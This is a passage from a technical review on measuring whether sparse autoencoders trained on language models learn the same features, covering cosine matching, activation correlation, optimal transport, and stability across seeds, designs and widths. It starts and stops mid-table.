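| 0.19 to 0.34 | 975 | 3.3 |
| 0.34 to 0.58 | 1,423 | 4.1 |
| 0.58 to 1.00 | 13,640 | 8.3 |

The ratings support some threshold between moderate and high cosines, but not 0.7 in particular, because the top range is too wide to show where the descriptions start to agree. In one of Paulo and Belrose's examples, a pair with a cosine of 0.75, both descriptions are about percent signs. In another, with a cosine of 0.44, one description is about abbreviated names in legal citations and the other is about punctuation. They chose the low-cosine examples to show pairs where only one feature has a clear description, so the examples illustrate the contrast but don't show how common it is.

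Song and colleagues also tested PW-MCC on artificial data, where they could compare each dictionary with the true features. With 16 features in 8 dimensions, TopK SAEs recovered the features with a mean cosine of 0.97, and ReLU SAEs with 0.63. PW-MCC between runs settled at similar values. However, two random dictionaries of this size would score roughly 0.6, because 16 directions in 8 dimensions can't be far apart, so the ReLU result is barely better than chance.

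PW-MCC can also be much lower than an SAE's similarity to the true features. SAEs with 160 latents, trained on data with 80 features, had a mean cosine of 0.95 with the true features but a PW-MCC of only 0.77. Song and colleagues explain that an SAE with spare latents can represent the same feature in several equally good ways, and different runs learn different ones. The 0.95 is also an average over only the 80 best-matching latents, while the 0.77 is over all 160. If those 80 match one another across runs at about 0.9, the other 80 must match at only about 0.6.

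### Matching by when latents fire

Cosines don't work between different host models, which is why Lan and colleagues and Wang and colleagues matched latents by activation correlation instead.

One can also match features one-to-one by comparing which inputs they fire on. *Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?* (2024) used the Hungarian algorithm to match SAE latents from two different models of gene activity. It based similarity on Jaccard overlap, the size of the intersection of two sets divided by the size of their union. If one latent fires on inputs 1, 2 and 3 and another on inputs 2, 3 and 4, their overlap is 2/4.

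| Measure | What it compares | Works across host models? |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum cosine | Decoder directions | No |
| PW-MCC | Decoder directions, one to one | No |
| Encoder and decoder agreement | Both directions, one to one | No |
| Activation correlation | Strength of firing on shared inputs | Yes |
| Jaccard overlap of firing | Which shared inputs make a latent fire | Yes |

### When direction and firing disagree

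Within one host model, researchers can use either kind of measure, but Suvorikova and colleagues proved that either can be 1 while the other is 0.

Suppose that "Monday" adds the same direction $g$ to the activation in English and French text, and that each language adds a direction of its own. SAEs A and B each have one latent for Monday in English and another for Monday in French, plus latents for the two languages. All four Monday latents have the decoder direction $g$, but their encoders can distinguish the two contexts by also reading the language direction. A's English Monday latent and B's French Monday latent then have a decoder cosine of 1 but never fire on the same token, so their activation similarity is 0. Matching by decoder can't identify which of B's two Monday latents is the right partner, since all the cosines are equal, but matching by encoder could.

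For the opposite case, suppose that the only capitalised words in a text are the names of weekdays. Each of these tokens has the activation $g_1 + g_2$, where $g_1$ represents weekdays, $g_2$ represents capital letters, and the two are perpendicular. A's weekday latent and B's capital-letter latent fire on the same tokens with the same strength, so their activation similarity is 1 even though their cosine is 0. Adding text with other capitalised words would lower their activation similarity, so this false match depends on the sample.

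In trained SAEs, decoder matches tend to fire together. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* found a high correlation between decoder similarity and a measure of joint firing for similar latents, and used decoder similarity because it took much less compute. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) tested this in more detail in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents on Pythia-70m from three seeds and called a latent stable if it had a decoder match of at least 0.7 in both of the other SAEs. Over 1.3 million tokens, the median correlation between the activations of a stable latent and its match was 0.90, whether the SAEs had 64 or 128 active latents per token. The median correlation with the second-best match was at most 0.03.

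A dictionary may have many directions close together, so a latent could pass the threshold by matching a neighbour of its true counterpart. If that happened often, agreement in firing should be weakest in crowded parts of the dictionary. Instead, it was strongest there, with a correlation of 0.95 in the most crowded tenth and 0.87 in the most isolated tenth for SAEs with 64 active latents.

Lim and colleagues also rotated one dictionary at random before matching. The rotation wouldn't affect RSA on correctly paired latents, but no pair scored above 0.7 after it, so the matches between real dictionaries can't be a by-product of how densely the directions are packed.

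Crowding itself helped predict which latents were stable. Lim and colleagues measured it as a latent's average cosine with its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. When they compared a stable latent with an unstable one, the stable latent was more crowded 82% of the time, but more frequently active only 61% of the time. Combining crowding with five other statistics identified the stable latent 87% of the time. Researchers could therefore estimate which latents would have a match before training a second SAE. A predictor fitted on Pythia-70m worked almost as well on larger Pythia models. It also worked on GPT-2 small, but only after rescaling the statistics to that model.

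Lim and colleagues trained all of their SAEs on the data in the same order, which probably makes latents easier to match. They also point out that firing together doesn't show that two latents play the same causal role. Showing that requires interventions on the host model.

Latents can also fire together without having similar directions. Suvorikova and colleagues compared five SAEs that differed only in seed. Each had 64 latents and was trained on a 64-dimensional layer of a small model of children's stories. The table shows averages over the ten pairs of SAEs, measured on stories about families and about animals.

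| Measure | Family | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder cosine, one to one | 0.408 | 0.408 |
| Latents with a decoder match of at least 0.7 | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Activation similarity, one to one | 0.570 | 0.570 |
| Latents with an activation match of at least 0.7 | 28.7% | 30.9% |
| Pearson correlation of activations, one to one | 0.476 | 0.477 |

With the same threshold, about 1% of latents match by direction and about 30% by firing. Part of the difference arises because these SAEs activate 16 of their 64 latents on every token, so unrelated latents often fire together. Two latents that each fire on a quarter of tokens, independently and always at the same strength, have an activation similarity of 0.25. Pearson correlation subtracts the means and would give 0, which helps explain why its average is lower. A threshold chosen for one measure shouldn't simply be carried over to another.

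### Why thresholds miss split features

Suppose a general latent in A fires with strength $z$, and B has several narrower latents that divide its inputs among them. Each narrow latent has the same decoder direction as the general one and the same strength whenever it fires. Let $m$ be the general latent's average squared activation and $m_i$ the part of it that falls on the inputs of narrow latent $i$. Suvorikova and colleagues show that their activation similarity is

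$$\rho_{\text{act}} = \sqrt{\frac{m_i}{m}}.$$

If a general latent splits evenly into two narrow ones, its similarity to each is $\sqrt{1/2} \approx 0.71$, which barely passes a threshold of 0.7. An even split into three gives 0.58 and a split into four gives 0.5, as in the earlier example, so no pair passes. An uneven split can be just as misleading. If one narrow latent has 60% of the activation energy and another has 40%, their similarities to the general latent are 0.77 and 0.63. The general latent then matches the larger narrow latent, and the smaller one looks like a feature that only B has.

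Lowering the threshold to 0.5 would include the split into four, but also pairs that are only loosely related. A one-to-one assignment would still give the general latent a single partner at any threshold, so representing a split requires letting one latent correspond to several others.

### Dividing a latent among several partners

Optimal transport does this. It treats each dictionary as a distribution of weight over its latents and looks for the cheapest way to move one distribution onto the other. In the version that Suvorikova and colleagues use, a latent's weight is its share of the total activation energy. With decoder directions of length one,

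$$a_j = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z_j^2]}{\sum_{\ell}\mathbb{E}[z_\ell^2]},$$

and $b_k$ is the weight of latent $k$ in dictionary B. Latents that fire often and strongly count for more. The cost of moving weight from $j$ to $k$ depends on how differently they fire:

$$c_{jk} = 2\big(1-\rho_{\text{act}}(j,k)\big).$$

The cost of matching two features is 0 if their activations are proportional and 2 if they never fire together. The cost could instead be based on decoder directions or causal effects. The activation-based cost could in principle compare different host models because it doesn't use shared axes, though Suvorikova and colleagues tested it only within one model at a time.

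A transport plan is a table in which $P_{jk}$ is the weight that moves from $j$ to $k$. Every row must add up to $a_j$ and every column to $b_k$. The chosen plan minimises

$$\sum_{j,k} c_{jk}P_{jk} + \varepsilon\sum_{j,k}P_{jk}\log\frac{P_{jk}}{a_j b_k}.$$

The first sum is the transport cost. The second is a regularisation term that favours spreading weight over many partners. It makes the plan easier to compute and keeps it from changing abruptly, and $\varepsilon$ controls its strength. The plan then gives the total cost and the share of latent $j$'s weight that goes to $k$:

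$$D = \sum_{j,k}c_{jk}P_{jk}, \qquad T_{jk} = \frac{P_{jk}}{a_j}.$$

Since $D$ is a sum over pairs, one can also work out how much each latent contributes to the difference between the dictionaries.

Suppose A has a weekday latent with 80% of the weight and a "rage" latent with 20%. B has the same "rage" latent but splits weekdays into "Monday" and "Tuesday", with 60% and 20% of the weight. Without regularisation, the best plan is:

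| | B: Monday (0.6) | B: Tuesday (0.2) | B: rage (0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: weekday (0.8) | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |
| A: rage (0.2) | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

The weekday latent sends 75% of its weight to "Monday" and 25% to "Tuesday". Its activation similarities with them are $\sqrt{0.75} \approx 0.87$ and $\sqrt{0.25} = 0.5$, so the costs are 0.27 and 1. The total cost is 0.6 × 0.27 + 0.2 × 1 ≈ 0.36, and all of it comes from the weekday latent. A threshold of 0.7 would have left "Tuesday" without a match.

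The total cost is above zero even though B's latents replace the weekday latent perfectly. An even split into four would have a cost of 1 per unit of weight, half the maximum. Splitting therefore counts as a difference between dictionaries in the total, and only the shares show that a split has taken place.

Shares can also represent absorption. In the earlier example, "Lily" accounted for a quarter of female words. The plan would send 75% of the clean "female" latent to its counterpart and 25% to the latent that absorbed "Lily". Suvorikova and colleagues prove this split for these latents in isolation, as regularisation approaches zero. In a full dictionary, other latents compete for the same weight, so the shares can differ.

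The fixed row and column totals can also force mismatches. If two latents fire identically but one has 20% of the weight in A and the other only 10% in B, half the weight of A's latent must be matched to other latents in B. The weights could differ just because one SAE design shrinks its activations more unevenly than the other.

The soft matching distance, a related measure, gives every latent in a dictionary equal weight. For dictionaries of equal size, and without regularisation, it gives the same best total as a one-to-one assignment. If A has two latents and B has four, each latent in A has a weight of 1/2 and each in B has a weight of 1/4, so the weight of one latent in A can be split among several in B. Energy weights allow such splits even between dictionaries of equal size.

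### What transport finds between trained SAEs

In the children's-story model, Suvorikova and colleagues found two latents from different SAEs that both responded most strongly to "mom", "dad" and "my". On family stories, the plan sent 98.75% of the first latent's weight to the second. That weight made up only 54.76% of the second latent, which had about 1.8 times as much energy and received the rest from other latents. A yes-or-no match would hide this difference between the two directions.

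They also compared SAEs with different seeds on GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and a larger children's-story model, grouping each SAE's latents by energy. The strongest latents, which held half of the total energy, produced 16 to 29% of the transport cost, while the weakest, which held a tenth, produced 28 to 40%. This fits Song and colleagues' finding that rarely active latents match less well. Energy weighting therefore makes two dictionaries look more alike than weighting all latents equally would. In GPT-2, 6 to 11 latents out of thousands held half of the energy, and the strongest latents in these models often fired on punctuation and common function words.

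The result depends on the text because both the weights and the costs are computed from activations. For the five small SAEs, the average transport cost was 1.028 on animal stories and 1.054 on family stories. The difference is only 2.6%, but it had the same sign for all 190 pairs when Suvorikova and colleagues extended the comparison to 20 seeds. About 64% of the difference came from changes in the weights and 36% from changes in how similarly the latents fired. Decoder cosines can't detect this difference because decoder directions don't change with the text.

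The topic effect was less clear in the three larger models, where the confidence intervals from ten seeds all included zero. A small total change can also result from larger changes that nearly cancel. In one GPT-2 comparison, the weights lowered the difference by 0.0029 and the firing patterns raised it by 0.0027. Samples can also miss rare documents that have large effects. In a simulation where 0.5% of documents had a large effect, 145 of 200 samples of 64 documents contained none of them, and the confidence intervals from all 145 were wrong.

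Regularisation has a much larger effect on the shares. Comparing an SAE with itself provides a check, because each latent should then send all its weight to itself. The table shows this check for the small SAEs, along with the effective number of partners per latent when the seeds differ. That number is 1 if each latent has a single partner and 64 if each spreads its weight evenly over the dictionary.

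| $\varepsilon$ | Weight that stays on the same latent in a self-comparison | Effective partners, different seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 100% | 2.7 |
| 0.10 | 99.8% | 5.7 |
| 0.20 | 93.3% | 14.3 |
| 0.30 | 68.8% | 24.0 |
| 0.60 | 20.8% | 39.3 |

At $\varepsilon = 0.30$, the setting for the topic comparison above, the transport cost between an SAE and itself is about 0.38, so a cost of 1.03 between two SAEs should be compared with 0.38, not zero. The shares of 98.75% and 54.76% come from a plan with $\varepsilon = 0.10$, where an SAE matches itself almost perfectly. This isn't true for every model. When a Pythia-160M SAE was compared with itself at 0.10, only 28 to 29% of the weight stayed on the same latent, so most of a latent's weight could go to other latents even if the other dictionary contained an exact copy of it.

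## Do different autoencoder designs on one model find the same features?

Comparing designs also requires a seed baseline, because two TopK SAEs trained with different seeds might share no more latents than a TopK SAE and a JumpReLU SAE do.

### Two runs of one design

Agreement can be low, especially for large SAEs. Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents on a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B, and two SAEs trained from different seeds shared only 30% of their latents. Their smaller Pythia-160M SAEs shared 42% by the same test of encoders and decoders.

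Training more SAEs still leaves many latents unmatched. Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, and about 35% of the latents in a run had no match in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of a match in each run, only $0.58^8$, or about 1%, would remain unmatched. Some latents must therefore appear in most runs while others rarely recur. Many of the unmatched latents were still interpretable, and their descriptions predicted well when they would fire.

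The overlap fell when Paulo and Belrose added latents or let more of them be active at once, and it rose with longer training. On GPT-2, ReLU and Gated SAEs trained with an L1 penalty overlapped more across seeds than TopK SAEs, even at similar sparsity.

### How often a latent reappears

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured reproducibility for each latent separately. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, of which 64 were active per token. Every SAE saw the same billion tokens in the same order, so only the initialisation differed. For latent $i$ of one SAE, the reappearance probability is the share of the other 95 SAEs that contain a close match:

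$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{95}\sum_{k=1}^{95} \mathbf{1}\Big\{\max_j \cos\big(d_i,\, d_j^{(k)}\big) \ge 0.7\Big\}.$$

Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if $\hat p_i$ is at least 0.95 (a match in at least 91 of the 95 SAEs) and unstable if it is at most 0.05 (no more than four matches). They found that 52% of latents were stable, 10% were unstable and 38% were in between. The average probability was about 0.75, so a typical pair of runs had about three-quarters of their latents in common. This is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, probably in part because this measure ignores the encoders.

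Unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and they responded more often to fragments of words. Automatically generated descriptions used the word "substring" for 39% of unstable latents and 11% of stable ones, and "phrase" for 4% and 32%. GPT-5 distinguished the two groups with 88% accuracy from the descriptions alone.

Unstable latents also contributed less to the reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of latents, with four unstable ones for every stable one because the unstable ones were less active. Removing the stable latents still did far more damage, both to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions when the reconstruction replaced its activations.

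The unstable share fell as training increased from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, but it levelled off at about 8%.

As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable latents fell sharply, and most latents became unstable, over a wide range of cosine thresholds. SAE training alone therefore doesn't explain the high agreement on the trained model. Descriptions of latents from the random model could still score well, so a convincing description is not evidence that a latent will reappear in another run.

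### Stability by design

The same paper compares five designs at layer 7 of GPT-2, all with 16,384 latents. One of them, HierarchicalTopK, trains a single SAE to reconstruct activations at several values of $k$.

| Design | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
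| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 48 | 88.2% | 56.0% | 8.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 29 | 84.1% | 62.4% | 4.9% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

When both have about 60 active latents, ReLU's stable share is 29 percentage points higher than TopK's, but ReLU explains less of the variance. When they are roughly matched on reconstruction quality instead (ReLU with 91 active latents, TopK with 32), the gap falls by about half, to 14.5 points.

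JumpReLU's lead over TopK also varies with the settings, from 10 points with about 60 active latents to less than one point with about 30. Small differences in the table deserve some caution, because the table gives a stable share of 52.2% for TopK, while the paper elsewhere gives 44.7% for what appears to be the same setting.

Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that an SAE has fewer equally good solutions when its constraint is tighter. This would explain why TopK SAEs become less stable as $k$ rises. It might also explain the results for ReLU and HierarchicalTopK, since an L1 penalty or the need to work at several values of $k$ rules out some dictionaries that a plain TopK SAE could learn.

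SAEs can sometimes be made more stable with little loss of reconstruction quality. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from many TopK runs, removed near-duplicates and initialized a new SAE with the ones that reappeared most often. After brief further training, the new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. Some of its latents became less reproducible during this training, which suggests that the less stable directions are useful for reconstruction.

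All the percentages in the table compare SAEs of the same design, so they don't show whether a ReLU SAE and a TopK SAE find the same features. Every ReLU run might learn one latent for punctuation, while every TopK run might learn separate latents for commas and full stops. Each design would then be perfectly stable on punctuation across runs, but the two designs would learn different latents. Or the ReLU dictionaries might also contain all of the stable TopK latents. To tell which is true, we would need to match latents across designs.

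### Different latents in the same subspace

Even within one design, two latents that fail to match may describe the same part of the activation space. For example, three directions 120 degrees apart in a plane can reconstruct any point in it with non-negative activations, and so can the same three directions rotated by 60 degrees. The highest cosine between a direction in one set and a direction in the other is 0.5, so none of them match at a threshold of 0.7.

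Gerasimov and colleagues tested this idea on artificial activations in 32 dimensions. Of 100 true features, 80 pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. TopK SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run. Latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time and matched the true features poorly, although different runs placed them in similar subspaces.

They then looked for the same pattern in GPT-2. To measure how many dimensions a set of latents occupies, they used the effective rank of its decoder directions,

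$$\text{ER} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_\ell \sigma_\ell},$$

where the $\sigma_k$ are the singular values. Two equally strong directions have an effective rank of 2, but if one accounts for 90% of the total and the other for 10%, it is only 1.4. For sets of equal size, unstable latents had an effective rank of 59 to 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for stable ones.

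To test whether runs share this subspace, Gerasimov and colleagues took the main directions of the unstable latents in run $a$ and measured how much of the unstable latents in run $s$ lies within them:

$$\text{EV}^{(a\to s)} = \frac{\lVert P_a X_s\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X_s\rVert_F^2}.$$

Here $X_s$ holds the decoder directions from run $s$, and $P_a$ projects them onto the subspace from run $a$. The subspace from one run approximated the unstable latents of other runs well, even though few of those latents had individual matches.

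The result for GPT-2 is weaker than the one for the artificial plane. An effective rank of 59% is still about 450 dimensions, and a random subspace of that size would on average keep 59% of the squared length of any set of directions. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable latent arises this way. But some of the disagreement between two dictionaries, whether or not they have the same design, may come from different choices of direction within a region that both cover.

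### What each design can find

There are also reasons to expect designs to differ systematically. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes each design by the receptive fields of its latents. A latent's receptive field is the set of activations that make it fire.

A ReLU latent with encoder row $w$ and bias $b$ is active where $w^\top x + b > 0$, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. JumpReLU moves the boundary but keeps it flat. A single latent can therefore isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from all others.

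Suppose two concepts lie in the same direction from the origin, one with strength 1 and the other with strength 3. A flat boundary can separate them, but the weaker concept's side also contains the origin and any other concepts close to it. So no ReLU or JumpReLU latent can fire on the weaker concept alone if there are other concepts near the origin.

In a TopK SAE, whether a latent fires depends on its rank among all the latents. If the encoder has no biases, multiplying an activation by three also multiplies every latent's value by three, so the same $k$ latents remain the largest. TopK therefore separates concepts by angle, and it can't separate the two concepts in this example either. Its receptive fields are more flexible than those of ReLU, but it must use the same number of latents for every input.

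Hindupur and colleagues tested these predictions on artificial clusters of points, with each cluster standing for a concept. They scored each latent by its F1 score, which combines how many of the concept's points the latent fires on with how rarely it fires on other points. For a cluster that a flat boundary could separate from the others, the best ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached a perfect score of 1. For a cluster of smaller activations that no flat boundary could separate, they never exceeded 0.5. A latent would score 0.5 if it fired on every point in the cluster and on twice as many points outside it. TopK latents had middling scores on both clusters.

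Another experiment used five concepts that varied along 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained at least 80% of a concept's variance only when $k$ exceeded the concept's number of dimensions. For example, the 6-dimensional concept needed a $k$ of 8. ReLU and JumpReLU used more latents for the higher-dimensional concepts and explained at least 80% of the variance for nearly all of them.

BatchTopK also lets the number of active latents vary between tokens, so it should avoid part of this problem. But in the GPT-2 comparison by Gerasimov and colleagues, BatchTopK and TopK were almost identical in stability and reconstruction. This suggests that fixing the count per token mattered little there, though the two designs may still have learned different latents.

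Hindupur and colleagues built SpaDE to show that a design can avoid both limits. Its latents respond to an activation's distance from learned points, and it isolated both kinds of cluster perfectly. Its best latents also matched parts of speech more closely than those of the other designs on a small Transformer trained on an artificial grammar, and matched object classes more closely on a vision model shown ten classes.

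These experiments show how designs could miss different concepts, but they don't measure how often this happens in a large language model. Their concepts are mutually exclusive, while a token in real text can be a noun, a country and part of a quotation at once. A low F1 score also shows only that no single latent isolates a concept, which may still be present in a combination of several latents.

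### Comparing designs directly

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison of designs in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* They trained SAEs of five designs on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B: ReLU with an L1 penalty, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. They also compared SpaDE and MFA, which differ from the usual SAE designs.

Bhalla and colleagues studied concepts that vary continuously, such as temperature, or in a cycle, such as the days of the week. In Llama's activations, these concepts form curves and surfaces, which they call manifolds. Days of the week form a circle, for example, and years form a helix. They traced the temperature manifold using 150 sentences that differed mainly in the number of degrees.

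They compared the SAEs by optimal transport in three ways:

| What they compared | Agreement between SAEs |
|---|---|
| Decoder directions | Weak, especially between SpaDE and the rest |
| Codes on random text | Slightly more consistent, but no clear alignment |
| Codes on inputs from one manifold | Strong |

Bhalla and colleagues conclude that different SAEs preserve the geometry of a concept but not the individual latents. An SAE can cover a curve with many latents, each active over one stretch of it, and there are many ways to place the stretches. On the manifold for years, most of the SAEs had some latents that fired on years with a particular final digit and others that tracked the decade.

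Suppose SAE A has temperature latents that peak at 0, 40, 80 and 120 degrees, and SAE B has latents that peak at 20, 60 and 100. Each latent's activation falls steadily from 1 at its peak to 0 at a distance of 40 degrees. At 50 degrees, A's latents for 40 and 80 are 0.75 and 0.25, while B's latents for 20 and 60 are 0.25 and 0.75. Multiplying each value by its latent's peak and adding the results gives 50 in both cases. The codes contain the same information, but no latent in A has a true counterpart in B. If temperatures are evenly spread, A's latent for 40 degrees has an activation similarity of 0.72 with B's latents for both 20 and 60. Both matches pass the usual threshold, and there is no reason to prefer either.

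Bhalla and colleagues point out that any SAE that reconstructs the activations well must keep their geometry in some form, so strong agreement on a manifold is partly to be expected, as it is with RSA on reconstructions. The weak agreement for decoder directions and for codes on random text is more informative.

Even that finding doesn't isolate the effect of design. The SAEs had either 32,768 or 65,536 latents, and their sparsity settings varied. SpaDE and MFA explained only about 62% and 55% of the variance, while the others explained at least 84%. Most importantly, the comparison has no separate baseline comparing two seeds of each design, so we can't tell how much weaker agreement was between designs than within them.

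In the same paper, Bhalla and colleagues chose three latents each for colours, days and temperature, then tested which similarity measures would sort the nine into the right groups. The cosine between decoder directions failed, and measures of which latents tend to fire together, or tend not to, worked best. RSA on decoder directions depends on the same cosines, so it could miss a grouping that two designs share. Nine latents are too few to show how common this failure is.

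### Dictionaries of different widths

Changing the number of latents can alter a dictionary as much as changing the design. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2, with widths from 768 to 98,304 latents. Between SAEs of the same width, 94% of latents had a decoder match above 0.7. But only 57% of the 1,536 latents in their second-smallest SAE had a close match in the smallest.

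A latent without a match could represent something the smaller SAE lacks, or it could divide up familiar material in a new way. To find out, Leask and colleagues inserted latents from the larger SAE into the smaller one, a method they call stitching. If the smaller SAE leaves an error $e = x - \hat x$ and the new latent adds $c$ to the reconstruction, the squared error becomes

$$\lVert e - c\rVert^2 = \lVert e\rVert^2 - 2\,e^\top c + \lVert c\rVert^2.$$

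The error falls only if $e^\top c$ is more than half of $\lVert c\rVert^2$, so the new latent must supply something that was missing. If the smaller SAE already represents the same information, $e$ contains little of it, and adding it again makes the reconstruction worse.

Latents from the larger SAE were added to the smaller one. Those with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to every latent in the smaller SAE tended to improve the reconstruction, and those above 0.7 tended to harm it. Adding all the low-cosine latents reduced the error by almost 10%. One of them fired on "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller SAE had cosines of about 0.3. The smaller SAE's error rose from 2.70 on other inputs to 3.29 on inputs where this latent was active, while the larger SAE's error rose about half as much, from 2.23 to 2.52.

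The threshold that separates the two groups varies between SAEs. For two Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, the best threshold was about 0.4. A latent with a cosine similarity of 0.5 would therefore probably carry new information in the GPT-2 SAEs but familiar information in the Gemma ones.

Larger dictionaries also combine features. Leask and colleagues give the example of three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can represent them with six latents, two of which are active for each coloured shape. A larger SAE can have nine latents, such as "blue square", with only one active at a time, which is sparser but adds no information. If the colour and shape directions are perpendicular and equally strong, the "blue square" latent has a cosine of 0.71 with both "blue" and "square", so it barely passes the threshold. A latent that combined three such features would have a cosine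 of only 0.58 with each and would look new.

Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of their 49,152-latent SAE to see how common such combinations are. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 latents, used about four for each direction and explained 55% of the variance. It broke down a latent for Albert Einstein into parts including science, famous people and Germany. Its latents resembled those of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents, so the large dictionary seems to be built partly from combinations of features that a smaller one represents separately. The unexplained 45% of the variance could include features that only the large dictionary has.

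Width also affects the seed baseline, though not always in the same direction. In TopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, Gerasimov and colleagues found that increasing the width from 16,384 to 65,536 latents lowered the stable share at all three layers they tested. At layer 18, it fell from 68% to 51%. On GPT-2, the share fell from 48% to 43% at layer 10 but rose from 34% to 39% at layer 4. Paulo and Belrose found lower overlap in wider SAEs, while Lan and colleagues saw no clear trend.

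### Holding width, sparsity and training fixed

A fair comparison of designs starts with SAEs of equal width. Rajamanoharan and colleagues, for example, trained JumpReLU, Gated and TopK SAEs on Gemma 2 9B, all with 131,000 latents, at several levels of sparsity. Equal width may not be enough if many of one design's latents never fire. Training does little to align those latents with any feature, so researchers should report how many there are or compare only the active ones.

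Sparsity is harder to match. In a TopK SAE the researcher chooses $k$, but the number of active latents in a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE depends on the penalty and the data. Leask and colleagues used the same penalty for all their GPT-2 SAEs, and the average number of active latents rose from 35 in the smallest SAE to 44 in the one with 12,288 latents. They also criticise the original evaluation of JumpReLU for directly comparing SAEs with substantially different sparsity.

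One remedy is to penalize distance from a target instead of using the usual penalty, for example with $(L_0/L_0^{\text{target}} - 1)^2$, where $L_0$ is the average number of active latents. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses this for JumpReLU SAEs with a target of 256, while adding varying amounts of noise to the encoder. $L_0$ still fell as low as 122 with the most noise and overshot the target by 30% in another run. The paper therefore compares only runs with 240 to 320 active latents. Within that range, a relationship between reconstruction quality and the stability of the chosen latents disappeared.

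*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* shows that one can adjust sparsity after training by changing the activation rule, for instance by applying a different $k$, although ordinary TopK SAEs work less well above the $k$ they were trained with. This could make two sets of codes equally sparse, but it doesn't change the decoder directions, so RSA on the dictionaries would still reflect the sparsity used in training.

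Comparing designs at a single level of sparsity can also hide a difference between them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B over a range of levels and measured the similarity between decoder directions within each dictionary. High similarity can be a sign that latents have mixed several features. The two designs behaved alike with few active latents, but with many, similarity rose much more in BatchTopK, and its latents were worse at identifying known concepts. Similarity was lowest at about 200 active latents for BatchTopK and 250 to 300 for JumpReLU, so the best sparsity level may also differ between designs.

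Researchers usually can't match two designs on both sparsity and reconstruction quality at the same time. In the GPT-2 table, a TopK SAE with 64 active latents explains 89% of the variance, while a ReLU SAE with 62 explains 83%. Researchers can train each design at several sparsity levels, then compare the designs once at equal sparsity and once at equal reconstruction quality. A difference that appears in both comparisons is more likely to come from the design.

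Other parts of the training recipe also matter. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compares TopK and JumpReLU SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with the same width and similar training. Removing JumpReLU latents did more damage than removing TopK latents, the reverse of what the paper had found when it compared SAEs from different models and recipes. Median degradation on a logarithmic scale was 2.06 for one JumpReLU SAE and 0.51 for another trained with a different recipe. The paper suggests that the length of the decoder directions may be responsible, since only one recipe fixed it at 1. Unequal lengths would also affect RSA with Euclidean distances, so researchers should rescale the directions to equal length before comparing them.

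With these factors fixed, the simplest useful experiment has four SAEs, two seeds of each design. This gives a score within each design, $r_{AA}$ and $r_{BB}$, and a score between designs, $r_{AB}$. If each run's distances consist of a part that its design always produces and independent noise, the correlation between the designs' consistent parts is

$$\rho_{AB} = \frac{r_{AB}}{\sqrt{r_{AA}\,r_{BB}}}.$$

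Suppose two ReLU runs have an RSA score of 0.8 and two TopK runs have a score of 0.5. The highest score to expect between a ReLU run and a TopK run is then $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.5} \approx 0.63$, which is above the TopK baseline because the ReLU run contains less noise. An observed score of 0.5 would equal the score for two TopK runs, but it would not show that the designs find the same features, because it implies a correlation of 0.79 between the parts that are consistent across runs of each design. The formula is exact only for Pearson correlations. It also requires the same latents in all the comparisons, so researchers would first have to find a set with partners in all four SAEs.

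## When does a similarity score mislead?

A similarity score can mislead even after correcting for random seeds, because each measure misses some real differences between dictionaries and is affected by others that have little to do with their features. Two dictionaries can score 1 with no matching latents, or close to 0 despite having all the same features.

### A perfect score for opposite directions

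Suppose dictionary A has three decoder directions of length one in a plane, at 0, 30 and 90 degrees. Dictionary B has three at 180, 210 and 270 degrees, which are A's directions after half a turn. Two unit directions separated by an angle $\theta$ are $2\sin(\theta/2)$ apart, so the distances in both dictionaries are 0.52, 1.00 and 1.41, and the RSA score is 1. The cosines between the two dictionaries are:

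| | B: 180° | B: 210° | B: 270° |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 0° | −1 | −0.87 | 0 |
| A: 30° | −0.87 | −1 | −0.5 |
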